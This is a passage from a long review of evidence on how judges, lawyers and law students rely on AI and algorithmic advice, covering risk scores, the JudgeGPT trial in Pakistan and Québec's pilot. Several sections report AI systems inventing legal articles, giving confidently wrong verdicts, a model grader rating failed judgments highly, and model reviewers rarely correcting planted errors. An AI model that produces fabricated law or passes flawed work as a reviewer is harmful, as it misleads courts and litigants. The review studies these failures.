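The problem was largely the tool's output. After years of public opposition, the commission had agreed not to show judges the risk scores, so the tool instead advised them to order additional information about low- and high-risk defendants, usually in a report by a probation officer. In many counties these reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant, and in others they already included a different risk assessment. Following the advice made more work for everyone and could harm the people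 it was supposed to help, because a report could take 60 days, which might mean two more months in jail for someone facing a minor sentence.

Pruss's interviews don't show how common each reason was across the state, and the pandemic had disrupted the commission's efforts to explain the tool. But the interviews suggest that a court's routines can matter more than a judge's attitude to machines. If so, the same judges could end up using an AI tool that fits those routines.

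### Agreement, influence and error

The best-designed test with judges is a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American tool that scores defendants on nine factors. Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues compared decisions made with and without it. According to *Man and machine*, the trial covered 1,891 cases, and decisions made with the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time. But the assessment did not significantly change how often judges released people who went on to offend, or how often they were too strict with people who would not have. This held across race and gender.

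The 70% may include many decisions that would have matched the recommendation even if no one had seen it. The tool changed almost nothing if 68% would have matched anyway, but a great deal if only 40% would have. Separating influence from agreement requires a comparison with the control group, like the one the cut-off made possible in Virginia. The error rates are more informative, and they suggest that the assessment neither helped nor harmed decisions by much.

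*Man and machine*, a later analysis by Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, compared the tool's recommendations with human decisions made without it. It found that the tool was wrong more often than the human decisions, mainly because it recommended unnecessary cash bail. Judges in that court were therefore often right to override the tool.

In some places, judges often override risk scores. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the judges it studied performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail cases, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. Frequent overrides therefore show that judges are acting independently, but not that they are deciding well. According to *Man and machine*, which gives the number of judges as 62, the more successful ones seemed to make better use of facts outside the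 algorithm. They were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct.

Older laboratory experiments also found that scores had some influence, but the participants were members of the public, not judges. In one, online volunteers rated the risk posed by 40 real defendants after seeing scores that the experimenters had raised or lowered by up to three points. Volunteers who saw the raised scores gave an average rating of 5.96 out of 10, compared with 3.88 for those who saw the lowered scores, so the scores evidently worked as anchors. But in a companion experiment with unaltered scores, seeing them did not significantly change how accurately people predicted reoffending.

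*Man and machine* describes two other experiments from 2019. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that an algorithm's advice made people's predictions more accurate, though still less accurate than the algorithm's own. They also found that the advice's influence on predictions about high-risk defendants differed by race. In a study by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. They had already committed to an answer, which may partly explain why they changed so few.

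*Man and machine*, by Arthur Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi, concludes that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. In their view, this should calm fears that such tools cause automation bias. The conclusion about modest effects seems about right for most tools, although the research is uneven. One meta-analysis of 22 studies found small falls in incarceration and reoffending after courts adopted a tool, but the researchers judged more than half of those studies to be at serious risk of bias.

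The second conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. An override rate does not measure over-reliance, because it counts departures from good and bad advice alike. The review also omits Albright's Kentucky study, the clearest demonstration that a recommendation can influence judges. That study doesn't prove over-reliance, because nobody knows how many of the additional releases were mistakes, but it does show that judges who override a recommendation about half the time can still be responding to it.

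### Would judges resist a draft in the same way?

Most of the reasons judges had for disregarding risk scores apply poorly to AI drafts. The strongest reason was that a score covers only part of what a judge has to decide. Virginia's tool estimated the risk of reoffending, but judges also cared about how much punishment a 20-year-old deserved. A draft sentencing decision can discuss his age, prospects and remorse, and then explain why he should go to prison anyway. The judge may still disagree, but she can no longer dismiss the advice for leaving out what matters to her. If the draft weighs those factors badly, she has to work out where it went wrong.

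Judges can be wary of scores and still follow advice. *Man and machine* cites a 1975 study by Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konecni of how judges set bail. The judges claimed to consider many factors but seemed to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. The study is half a century old, and prosecutors have authority and a continuing relationship with the judge that software lacks. But an AI draft is more like a prosecutor's recommendation than like a score of 13, in that it proposes an answer to the whole question and can argue for it.

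Judges also have a stronger practical incentive to use drafts than risk scores. Using Pennsylvania's tool meant ordering reports that judges did not want and then waiting for them, while a drafting tool saves judges from writing a document themselves. Judges in Virginia lost interest in a score that gave them little information, but people seldom stop using something that saves them hours of work. If drafts are useful, judges will probably rely on them more over time.

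The saving in time can affect the outcome even if the judge has no bias at all. Let *q* be the probability, in her own estimation, that the draft reaches the wrong result. If she signs, she is wrong with probability *q*. If she rules the other way, she is wrong with probability 1 − *q*. Ruling the other way therefore reduces her chance of error by 2*q* − 1. Suppose she would spend *V* hours to turn a ruling that is certainly wrong into one that is right, and that rewriting the order takes *W* hours. She will rewrite it only if:

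(2*q* − 1) × *V* > *W*

With a risk score, *W* is close to zero, so she departs whenever *q* is above 50%. If *W* is four hours with a draft and *V* is ten, she departs only when *q* is above 70%. When *q* is between 50% and 70%, she signs an order she believes is probably wrong. Few judges would reason so coldly, but the hours saved could still tempt them. The Kentucky judges had almost nothing to write when they departed, yet the recommendation still influenced them.

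The judge could ask the tool to draft an order reaching the opposite result, which would take minutes. That would save most of the typing, an advantage over asking a clerk who has spent a week on the first version. She would still have to check the second draft, which may be as long as the first and cite different cases. She would also have to doubt the first result enough to ask.

Protection from blame is the one influence that may be weaker with AI drafts than with risk scores. Kentucky's recommendation came from the legislature, and a judge could mention it in public. An AI draft is usually private, and a judge who blames it for a mistake admits that she signed something she had not checked properly. Judge Wingate explained that a clerk had used an AI tool, but an appeals court still took the case away from him. Fear of embarrassment should make judges more careful, at least about invented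 cases and plaintiffs. It gives them less reason to look for a weak but respectable result, because that would not embarrass them.

This could change if a court system approves a drafting tool and expects judges to use it. A judge who signed the official draft would then have an excuse if the ruling proved wrong, while one who discarded it would have to defend her decision alone. If the courts also recorded each departure from the draft, as Virginia's sentencing commission does for its guidelines, judges would have another reason to keep it. These incentives could lead a judge to sign the draft even if she had no automation bias.

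## Do lawyers and law students catch errors in AI legal work?

No published study appears to have measured how many errors lawyers or judges find in a complete AI draft of a ruling. In the closest experiment, law students caught most of the mistakes an AI tool made in checking court files, but they were reviewing short yes-or-no recommendations, each linked to the evidence.

### What court staff missed in four minutes

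The experiment grew out of a project on default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so there is usually no opposing lawyer to point out a mistake. Staff at the county's Superior Court receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in these cases each year. Research attorneys have to check more than a dozen legal requirements for each request. They spend an estimated four minutes on each, based on the caseload and staff hours. The files average about 55 pages, so that is a little over four seconds a page.

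In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. Three law students independently checked each file, taking 14 minutes on average, and the majority view counted as the right answer. In 4% of the cases, they found a defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed after the four-year limit. In 10%, the court should have awarded less money, and in 32%, the company should have corrected its papers before judgment was granted.

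The researchers picked 92 of these cases from a list of requests, regardless of whether the court had granted them. Six had defects that should have barred judgment, but the court rejected none of the 92 on the grounds in the audit. If staff caught 40% of such defects, they would have had about a 5% chance of missing all six (0.6⁶), so the true catch rate was probably lower. Some of the six may be arguable, since the students agreed only moderately on a few requirements, but the court's own judges and attorneys helped write the criteria.

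The court did this work without AI. Its record supports Ehrlich's point that the fair comparison for an AI tool is an overburdened court. It also suggests that a reviewer with four minutes can miss a serious defect even without having read a persuasive draft.

### Law students with an AI assistant

Worledge and colleagues then built a tool, the Default Assistant, that checks a file against seven requirements. For each part of a requirement, it shows "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", a short explanation, and a quotation or table from the file with a link to the page. One explanation gives the date of the debtor's last payment and cites the sentence in the complaint that states it.

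Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes and then worked through 12 cases each, with a limit of ten minutes per case. Some students saw the tool's recommendations, and the others had only the file and the same checklist. Students with the tool got about 94% of requirements right, compared with about 88% for the others, a difference of 5.3 percentage points. They were also 25.9% faster, spending about 37 seconds on each requirement instead of 49.

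| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
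| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |

The tool helped most when students had to search many pages for one fact, such as a payment date. Once the tool found the page, checking the fact took seconds. This fits Sánchez's suggestion that AI helps most when its output is easy to check.

The researchers measured reliance by comparing students who had seen the tool's recommendation with students who had worked alone, in cases where the tool was wrong. Students with the tool caught most of its mistakes. Over-reliance appeared across requirements, but it affected only a few cases for each one. The gains from appropriate reliance, where the tool's correct advice prevented a mistake, outweighed these losses.

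Students caught most of the tool's mistakes, but with its help they were only about one percentage point more accurate than the tool alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The percentages in the table imply about 165 errors by students alone, 104 by the tool alone and 90 by students with the tool, out of 1,428 decisions each. If students corrected more than half of the tool's 104 errors, they let through fewer than 52, so at least 38 of their 90 errors must have come from rejecting correct recommendations.

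Most of the improvement over unaided students came from fewer false alarms. Students alone often rejected requirements that the company had met. The published rates imply that students with the tool raised about 67 fewer false alarms and found about 75 of 89 defects, while students alone found about 67. For defects serious enough to bar judgment, students with the tool found nine out of 11 and students alone found eight.

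This makes it hard to predict how the tool would affect the court's review, which had the opposite problem. The court's staff rejected almost nothing, so they have few false alarms to eliminate and many more defects to find. Worledge and colleagues think the tool might raise the number of justified rejections more in court than it did among their students. But a hurried reviewer who already tends to approve everything could also use "Satisfied" as a convenient reason to keep doing so.

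Time and a checklist may have mattered more than AI. Students without the AI tool found eight of 11 serious defects when they had ten minutes, recent training and a list of questions to answer. The court had found none of six. The two sets of cases are small and not identical, but the difference in detection rates between the court and these students is far larger than the difference between students with and without the tool.

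The recommendations in the experiment were also easier to review than an AI draft would be. Each one answered a question the researchers had already chosen, so the tool could not leave out an issue. A student who disagreed clicked "Not Satisfied" and did not have to rewrite anything. The explanations were a sentence or two long and contained little argument intended to persuade. A judge reading ten pages on why an injunction should be granted has to work out which questions the draft should have addressed before she can tell whether it answered them correctly.

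### Summaries, highlighting and revisions

The form of AI help affects how much of the original document a legal reader still has to read. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 American law students three complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) and asked them factual questions about each. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw AI highlighting of the words that most influenced the summary, some saw both, and some saw neither.

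Highlighting alone reduced the average time from about 22 minutes to just under 16. Summaries alone saved no significant time, and adding a summary to the highlighting seemed to cancel part of the highlighting's benefit. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group. Highlighting leaves the text of the complaint unchanged, so students who used it found their answers in the original words.

The students also rated whether each plaintiff deserved to win. The summaries had no detectable effect on these ratings, even though one stated as fact that the defendant had discriminated against the plaintiff because of his race. This is mildly reassuring about anchoring, but students without the summary had read the same accusation at length in the complaint.

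The experiment could not show whether students catch errors, because the summaries they saw contained almost none. Nielsen and colleagues chose complaints whose summaries two attorneys had both judged ready to publish, which was true of 58 out of 100. They also describe an earlier study of two legally trained employees who checked summaries from the same tool. Highlighting cut their checking time from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint, and they reported more trust in the summaries. That study did not measure the quality of their work, so it is not known whether they missed more errors at the faster pace.

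A randomised trial at the University of Minnesota comes closer to the situation of a judge who has already worked through a case. About 100 law students wrote a legal memo without AI and then revised it with AI. They had 20 minutes for the revision, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that students with weak memos often improved them, but some students with strong memos made theirs worse.

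The students with strong memos had their own analysis to compare with the AI's suggestions, as Judge Rodriguez does when he asks for a draft after deciding on the judgment. Some of them seem to have accepted worse text anyway, but part of the pattern may be a statistical artefact. A memo with an unusually high mark was often marked a little generously, so it would tend to score lower the second time even if the text hadn't changed.

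An earlier stage of the trial gives some support for starting with AI. Half of the students had used AI to summarise the law from five sources, and they later wrote better memos than the others, even though nobody could use AI for the memos. But the students could consult their summaries while they wrote, so the better memos may have come from better notes rather than better understanding. On multiple-choice questions answered without notes, the students who had used AI did not do measurably worse.

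### Scepticism in words and in behaviour

Lawyers who distrust AI may still follow its advice. For *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,019 people with experience in law or law enforcement, including lawyers, paralegals and police. In one experiment, participants read short profiles of eight defendants and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could change their own. The researchers randomly attributed the second estimate to an algorithm, a judge with more than ten years' experience, or a survey of people like the participant, but showed the same numbers whatever the source.

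The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a lawyer first estimates 40%, sees advice of 70% and settles on 52%, the weight given to the advice is 12/30, or 0.4. The weight was below one half in 79% of cases, so people mostly stayed closer to their own view. But they gave the algorithm about 6% more weight than the judge, and the judge about 12% more than the survey. On a simpler measure, the distance between the final estimate and the advice, final estimates were about as close to the algorithm's advice as to the judge's.

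Participants' explanations often did not match what they had done. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" after changing every estimate to match the algorithm's. Another praised algorithms but ignored the advice completely. A judge's statement in a survey that she is wary of AI may therefore not reflect how she treats a draft.

Professional experience made little difference to the preference for algorithms. In a similar experiment, members of the American public also gave the algorithm about 6% more weight than the judge. But the preference depended on the task. When the participants chose sentences, they gave an algorithm and a judge about equal weight and relied most on prosecutors and experienced probation officers.

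These results don't show that the participants relied too much on the algorithm, because the experiment measured how far their estimates moved towards its advice but not whether the advice was right. Only about 3% of the participants had been judges, too few for separate results. The participants had also committed to an estimate before seeing the advice, which someone reading an AI draft may not have done.

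Evidence from law schools also suggests that knowing about AI errors is not enough to catch them. Armin Alimardani, a legal scholar at the University of Wollongong in Australia, set his students an assignment involving generative AI, taught them to verify its output, and gave them feedback on their attempts. As he reports in *Borderline disaster*, a notable portion still handed in fabricated or inaccurate material. LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI* calls this pattern "verification drift", in which people start out cautious but come to trust the polished answers. Such drift resembles the complacency of people who monitor reliable machines. It would mean that how carefully reviewers check a tool's output in their first week is a poor guide to how carefully they will check it in their sixth month.

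Bad experiences might make people more careful. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 law students in India about how often they check AI citations. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. But it could equally be that students who check more citations find more fakes. The answers were also self-reported, and Kennedy and colleagues' results are a reason to treat such reports with caution.

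### Judgments that looked sound at first

Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, requires candidates for membership to write a judgment as part of an exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the exam and asked the official examiners to mark the results. The pass mark was 50 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 4 Sonnet 30, and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, 8. All three got zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions. Claude's judgment cited articles that do not exist, and GPT-4.1's dealt with a problem that did not arise from the facts.

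At first glance, the judgments seemed formally correct and well written. Karp and colleagues report that even the examiners initially had the impression that the judgments were legally valid. One comment on GPT-4.1's judgment read, "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

This observation concerns first impressions, and the researchers did not measure how many examiners shared the impression or how long it lasted. The examiners read carefully and found the faults, so the study is some evidence that experts can catch serious errors in a complete AI judgment when finding faults is their whole task. A judge who receives a draft has other work to do and must decide how carefully to read it, with little besides her first impression to go on.

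Spot checks could also mislead a reviewer. In a separate test on about 100 past cases, GPT-4.1 extracted dates, fees and other formal details with about 98% accuracy. If she checked a handful of these details, she would probably find them all correct, and might then trust the legal reasoning, where the examiners found the worst faults.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o, mark the three judgments using the official criteria and a correct analysis of the case. It gave them 88, 90 and 85. Its scores for language were close to the examiners', but it gave each judgment 28 out of 30 for legal provisions, where the examiners had given zero. The judgments evidently looked right enough to pass a superficial check, even against a correct analysis.

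Current models would do far better on this exam, and a judge using one should see fewer invented articles. The remaining errors may be harder to spot. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said misleading summaries and inaccurate interpretations were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One described asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a real case that does not support that claim.

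A model's stated confidence doesn't help reviewers catch errors much either. John and colleagues gave three AI systems 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked them to rate their confidence in each verdict. Meta AI's assistant gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10 on 31.7% of the problems, Perplexity on 15% and ChatGPT on 6.7%. The researchers had told the systems to answer as a senior jurist and reach a definite verdict, which may have raised their confidence. Judgments are written in much the same way, so an AI-drafted one may sound just as confident.

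### The missing test of a complete draft

No published experiment seems to have given judges or lawyers a complete draft ruling with planted errors and counted how many they found. The most direct tests of this kind have used language models as reviewers.

In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), language models acting as judges received the correct record and material from counsel that contained a planted error. The error reached only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). But the models identified and corrected it only 9% of the time, rising to 25% when their instructions spelled out a duty to do so. In most of the other cases, the ruling did not use the false statement. A test on human judges would also need to distinguish correcting an error from leaving it out, because a judge who cuts a paragraph for length may remove an error without noticing it.

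Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted citation errors into excerpts from legal briefs, 1,300 in all, and tested whether AI models could find them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct, was only 55%, implying that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A judge using such a checker would spend much of her time confirming correct citations and might start to dismiss the warnings. The same excerpts could already be used to test law clerks, but nobody seems to have done so.

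Researchers have studied other questions in experiments with sitting judges. In the largest, with 1,559 judges in Pakistan, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomised access to an AI assistant and training in how to use it.

Real cases don't show how often reviewers catch errors, because the only known errors are those that somebody eventually found. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which neither the lawyer who filed non-existent authorities nor the trial court caught them, and the court relied on them in an order that an appeals court later vacated. Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations. Nobody knows how many similar errors judges corrected before signing or how many remain undiscovered.

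Courts that require judges to review AI drafts are therefore relying on a catch rate that nobody has measured. It could be high, since judges know more law than the students in Los Angeles, answer publicly for their decisions, and can spend more than ten minutes on an important case. The Polish examiners also found serious faults once they read closely. But the students missed some of the tool's mistakes even though they had a checklist, links to the evidence and no text to rewrite. The court's own staff, who were experienced but had only four minutes, missed all six serious defects in the sample. These results are compatible with judges finding nearly every error in a draft or very few.

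A single catch rate for all errors wouldn't show which kinds of error reviewers miss. Suppose that out of every ten errors in a tool's drafts, eight are false citations and two are omitted arguments. A judge who finds every false citation but never notices an omission has a catch rate of 80%, which doesn't help the parties whose arguments were left out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a New York judge's complaint that AI-generated filings ignore decisions from the appeals court whose rulings bind the trial judge. Checking the citations in such a filing may not reveal the omission, since every case cited may be real and accurately described.

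Omissions may also be more common than inventions. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of AI summaries of clinical records in which 3.45% left something out and 1.47% included something false. Court files differ from medical notes, but if drafts of rulings follow the same pattern, a test that plants only invented cases would measure how well judges catch the kind of error that is rarer and easier to find.

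Omissions matter most when judges decide first and let AI write afterwards, because these judges are likely to notice a missing argument only if they had considered it themselves. An experiment could plant the same omission in every draft and compare judges who had recorded their conclusions beforehand with judges who began from the draft.

Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court that would use people who review these cases for a living instead of students. It could show whether reviewers keep catching the tool's mistakes after months of finding it mostly right. However, they will still be checking answers to a fixed list of questions rather than a draft in which the AI also selected the questions.

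## What sitting judges did with AI assistants in Pakistan and Québec

In the largest trial of AI in court so far, judges in Pakistan resolved more cases when they had an AI assistant and training in using it, and litigants did not appeal more often. But about a fifth of the judges' requests asked the assistant to do part of the judging. A smaller pilot in Québec blocked such requests, and none of its judges reported that AI had influenced a decision. Neither project measured how many of the AI's mistakes the judges caught.

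### An assistant for half of Pakistan's trial judges

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Working with the country's judicial academy, Mehmood and colleagues built an assistant called JudgeGPT for the trial courts and recruited 1,559 volunteers, about half of all trial judges. They gave 1,197 judges access to the tool and training in how to use it. Another 180 got access and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182, the control group, took only the general course.

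These three groups combine two sets of recruits who were assigned differently. According to the plan that Mehmood and colleagues registered in October 2024, the first 979 recruits all got the tool and its training, and only the timing was random, either early in 2024 or that September. The researchers split only the 580 later recruits among the three groups. The first recruits reported heavier workloads and more confidence in their legal research, so the fairest comparison is among the 580. Among them, trained judges were about 8 percentage points more likely than the control group to say they used generative AI at least weekly, a difference that could be due to chance. In the full sample, the difference was 13 points.

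JudgeGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which newer models have long surpassed. Before answering, it searched 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes, which the researchers had split into passages of roughly 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The search used BM25, which ranks passages by how well their words match the search terms. The model then received the ten highest-ranked passages, the judge's question, and hidden instructions to cite only cases it had been given. Footnotes in the answer linked to the cited passages.

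This design should make invented precedents rarer and real ones easier to check, but it does less to prevent omissions. If the leading case uses different words from the search, it may rank eleventh and fall outside the ten-result limit. The judge will then see an answer with real citations and no sign that anything is missing. Ho and Martin found the same limit in the AI agent they tested.

The targeted training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with assignments and a final project. Judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the tool's answers against the sources. The lecturer warned them that language models are especially likely to invent answers to general legal questions that are not tied to a particular statute or precedent. In a ruling on AI in courts, Pakistan's Supreme Court likewise told judges to "trust-but-verify"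 and listed automation bias among the dangers, according to Nukta's *Use of AI in courts*.

Targeted training greatly increased judges' use of the tool. After 40 weeks, judges who received it had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, while those who took only the general course had sent fewer than 50.

### More cases and no more appeals

Pakistan publishes its court statistics by district, so the researchers could not count each judge's cases. Instead, they looked at whether districts with a larger share of judges in the first training group, which started in March 2024, resolved more cases that year than before. They estimated that a district would resolve 9,239 more cases a year if all its judges were in that group than if none were. In the median district, the share was about 20%:

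0.20 × 9,239 ≈ 1,848 additional cases a year, or 6.3% of the average of 29,201

There are several reasons to treat this figure with caution. Chance decided which volunteers got early training, but a district's share of trained judges also depends on how many of its judges volunteered, and districts with more volunteers may have been improving anyway. The researchers found no significant differences between districts in earlier caseloads, which reduces this concern. In 2024, the number of cases that Pakistan's trial courts closed also rose by 50%, from 3.3 million to almost 5 million, so the researchers had to separate a 6% effect from a much larger change. The paper's summary statistics also list a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, which is impossible for a share and suggests an error in the table or the data.

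The effect is also surprisingly large given how little the judges used the tool. The researchers calculate that each trained judge resolved 38.5 more cases a month, a third more than before. In the first six months, when only the first group had access, each judge averaged about 28 logged prompts a month, which would mean more than one additional ruling per prompt. Some of the gain probably had another cause, although a good template can speed up dozens of routine orders, and the training may have changed how judges worked even when they were not using the tool.

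Trained judges did not report longer hours, so if the whole gain is real, they resolved a third more cases in the same time and spent a quarter less time on each. The court statistics don't show whether they saved that time by typing less, which would not hurt litigants, or by reading less of the file, as critics of AI drafts fear.

The appeal figures are only weakly reassuring. Districts had about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, and raising the share of trained judges by 20 percentage points lowered that rate by less than 1%, a change that could be due to chance. The data cover a single year after the training began and count only appeals heard by other judges within the trial courts. Reversals by the High Courts would be better evidence of whether the rulings were right, but they may take several years to appear.

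A stable appeal rate would not prove that judges decided independently. People appeal when they expect to win and can afford the expense. They do not know what the judge asked JudgeGPT, and if a fluent judgment leaves out their best argument, they may conclude that the argument was weak. Better writing could therefore reduce appeals without making the outcomes more correct.

The appeal rate would also barely move if the tool did harm. Suppose a fifth of a district's judges use it, and it leads them to the wrong result in 5% of their cases. That adds ten wrong rulings per 1,000. If the losing parties appeal those rulings twice as often as usual, the appeal rate rises from 19.35 to 19.54 per 1,000. This 1% rise is about the size of the fall the researchers measured.

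### Whether the judgments improved

Mehmood and colleagues also tried to measure the quality of the judgments, using roughly 4,000 that judges had submitted as part of the courses. According to *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), it was infeasible for legal experts to evaluate large numbers of them, so a language model did most of the evaluation. It compared the clarity, presentation of facts and legal reasoning of judgments that the same judge had written before and after the course, without being told which came first. It rated the later judgment better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and targeted training, and in 42% for the control group.

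If nothing had changed, the later judgment should have won about half the time. It won nine percentage points more often than that among the trained judges and eight points less often in the control group. Almost half of the gap therefore comes from the control group's judgments apparently getting worse, and it is hard to see why a course on technology and law would cause that. Chance is a more likely explanation, since the analysis covered only 259 judges and a stricter test could not rule out chance as the cause of the whole difference.

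Two Pakistani lawyers checked the model's verdicts on 90 pairs of judgments. Excluding ties, they agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the model 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The model's verdicts therefore seem to match lawyers' preferences fairly well. But neither the lawyers nor the model had the case files, and a judgment that omits the defendant's best argument may read better because it is shorter. Language models can also overrate writing that only looks right, as GPT-4o did when it marked the Polish exam.

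Some AI writing reached the judgments. A detection tool classified about 15% of the text in the control group's judgments as AI-generated, and the share was about 8 percentage points higher for trained judges. The control group had no access to JudgeGPT but could use ChatGPT and similar tools, which helps explain its figure. In that group, 55% said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compared a specialised tool and training with whatever AI judges already used, rather than with judging without AI.

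### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

The researchers also used a language model to sort judges' conversations with JudgeGPT by what the judge seemed to want. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges sought information about the law. In about a fifth, they asked for help with a task whose conclusion they had already decided. Another fifth were substantive delegation, in which judges asked the AI to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input from them. The table gives the averages per judge, which differ slightly from the shares of all prompts.

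| What the judge wanted | Example | Share of an average judge's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Find precedents for dismissing a request for an injunction | 55% |
| Substantive delegation | Say whether a man accused of smuggling is entitled to bail | 18% |
| A task the judge had specified | Simplify this judgment for the parties | 17% |
| Feedback | Criticise the judge's own draft | 4% |

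Some judges delegated regularly and others rarely. Delegation made up 12.5% of conversations for the median judge, compared with an average of 18%, so a minority must have delegated much more. About 8% of the average judge's conversations asked outright how to rule in a particular case. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Users sent JudgeGPT about 378,000 prompts in the 27 months to May 2026. If a fifth were delegation, that would be about 75,000 requests.

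These categories describe what judges typed, which is an imperfect guide to who made the decision. A judge who had already decided to refuse bail might paste in the facts and ask for an order, and the model that sorted the conversations would classify this as delegation. Another judge might ask a different chatbot how to rule, adopt its answer, and then tell JudgeGPT to draft an order refusing bail, which would count as a task the judge had specified. The sorting model also was not given JudgeGPT's replies, so the categories cannot show whether its advice was good or whether the judge followed it.

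Requests for information are not necessarily safer than delegation. One judge asked whether a plaintiff must appear in person when filing a new family case. If JudgeGPT had wrongly answered yes, the judge might have turned the plaintiff away, even though the judge had not asked the tool to decide anything. Automation bias can affect a ruling through a single wrong statement of law. JudgeGPT's footnotes let a judge check such a statement, but the paper does not report how often judges opened them.

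Few judges used the tool to challenge their own thinking. Judge Rodriguez recommended asking AI to question a finished draft, but only 4% of the average judge's conversations sought feedback of any kind. Judges may not have thought to ask, or may not have had time with another hundred cases to decide that month.

Compared with the general course, the targeted training led judges to use AI more for improving their own text and summarising documents, and less for open legal questions. It also seems to have raised the share of tasks in which the judge had already decided the conclusion. These changes are sensible, since a judge can easily compare a corrected paragraph with her original. The shift towards summaries is more doubtful because checking a summary does not reveal what it left out, although Mehmood and colleagues also treat summaries as low-risk.

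Mehmood and colleagues describe judges as keeping control, but they do not claim that the targeted training reduced the share of prompts that were delegation. Even if it did, judges with that training used the tool so much more that they could have delegated more in total. Training can therefore make each use safer and still increase the number of rulings that AI influences. Suppose delegation made up 30% of prompts from judges with the general course and 15% from those with the targeted training. After 40 weeks, the first group would have delegated 15 of 50 requests and the second 30 of 200.

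Use of JudgeGPT later fell sharply. In March 2025, 692 people used it, sending 38 prompts each. By May 2026, only 234 of 1,531 registered users were active, sending 14 each. Judges may not steadily rely more on a tool that saves them time, or they may have switched to better tools. Both explanations are plausible, because JudgeGPT's models were ageing and judges could use commercial chatbots on their own. If many switched, the logs increasingly missed the AI use that mattered most.

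### Quebec's restricted assistants

The Superior Court of Québec was more cautious. From 8 December 2025 to 16 March 2026, it gave 22 volunteer judges, about 11% of its bench, nine AI assistants. One revised text and another translated it. Four found provisions in particular laws, such as the Civil Code, and one searched an internal handbook on family law. The last two corrected citation formats and solved computer problems.

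The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* (2025) excludes using AI to draft judgments "in whole or in part", help judges decide, interpret texts, summarise long ones or give legal opinions. Millán's early report that judges could use AI for draft judgments therefore seems to have been wrong, or to have meant help with language. The court configured the assistants to refuse the excluded tasks, and the ones for legislation could only reproduce provisions word for word. Each session began with a reminder to verify everything.

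The restrictions may not have fully worked. In the Superior Court of Québec's *Evaluation Report* (2026), six of the 19 judges who answered the final survey said they had used the assistants to summarise texts or documents. Some of these texts may have been short enough to be allowed, but the court concedes that such restrictions won't stop a determined user.

The court had planned a control group for the pilot but dropped it because the participants needed so much support, including weekly meetings. Instead, it gave seven of the 19 judges access throughout, withdrew access early for six, and gave six others access late. This design could show how judges felt about gaining or losing the tools, but not how their rulings compared with those of judges who never had them.

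The judges used the assistants in 893 sessions, more than half of them with the writing assistant. In the final survey, 84% said the tools had helped them do some tasks more efficiently, and 63% wanted the court to offer them to all its judges. They praised translation and revision most, and legal research less. 21% said the assistants had sometimes sent them in a wrong or misleading direction.

These results mainly concern language help and provide little evidence about AI drafts, because the assistants left the outcome and the reasons to the judge. Revising the language can still change a finding. If a judge writes that a witness was "not entirely reliable" and the assistant shortens this to "unreliable", the finding becomes harsher. Several judges said that the AI's wording was sometimes better than their own, which is when they would be most likely to accept it. The court did not compare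 texts before and after revision, so it is unknown whether any findings changed in this way.

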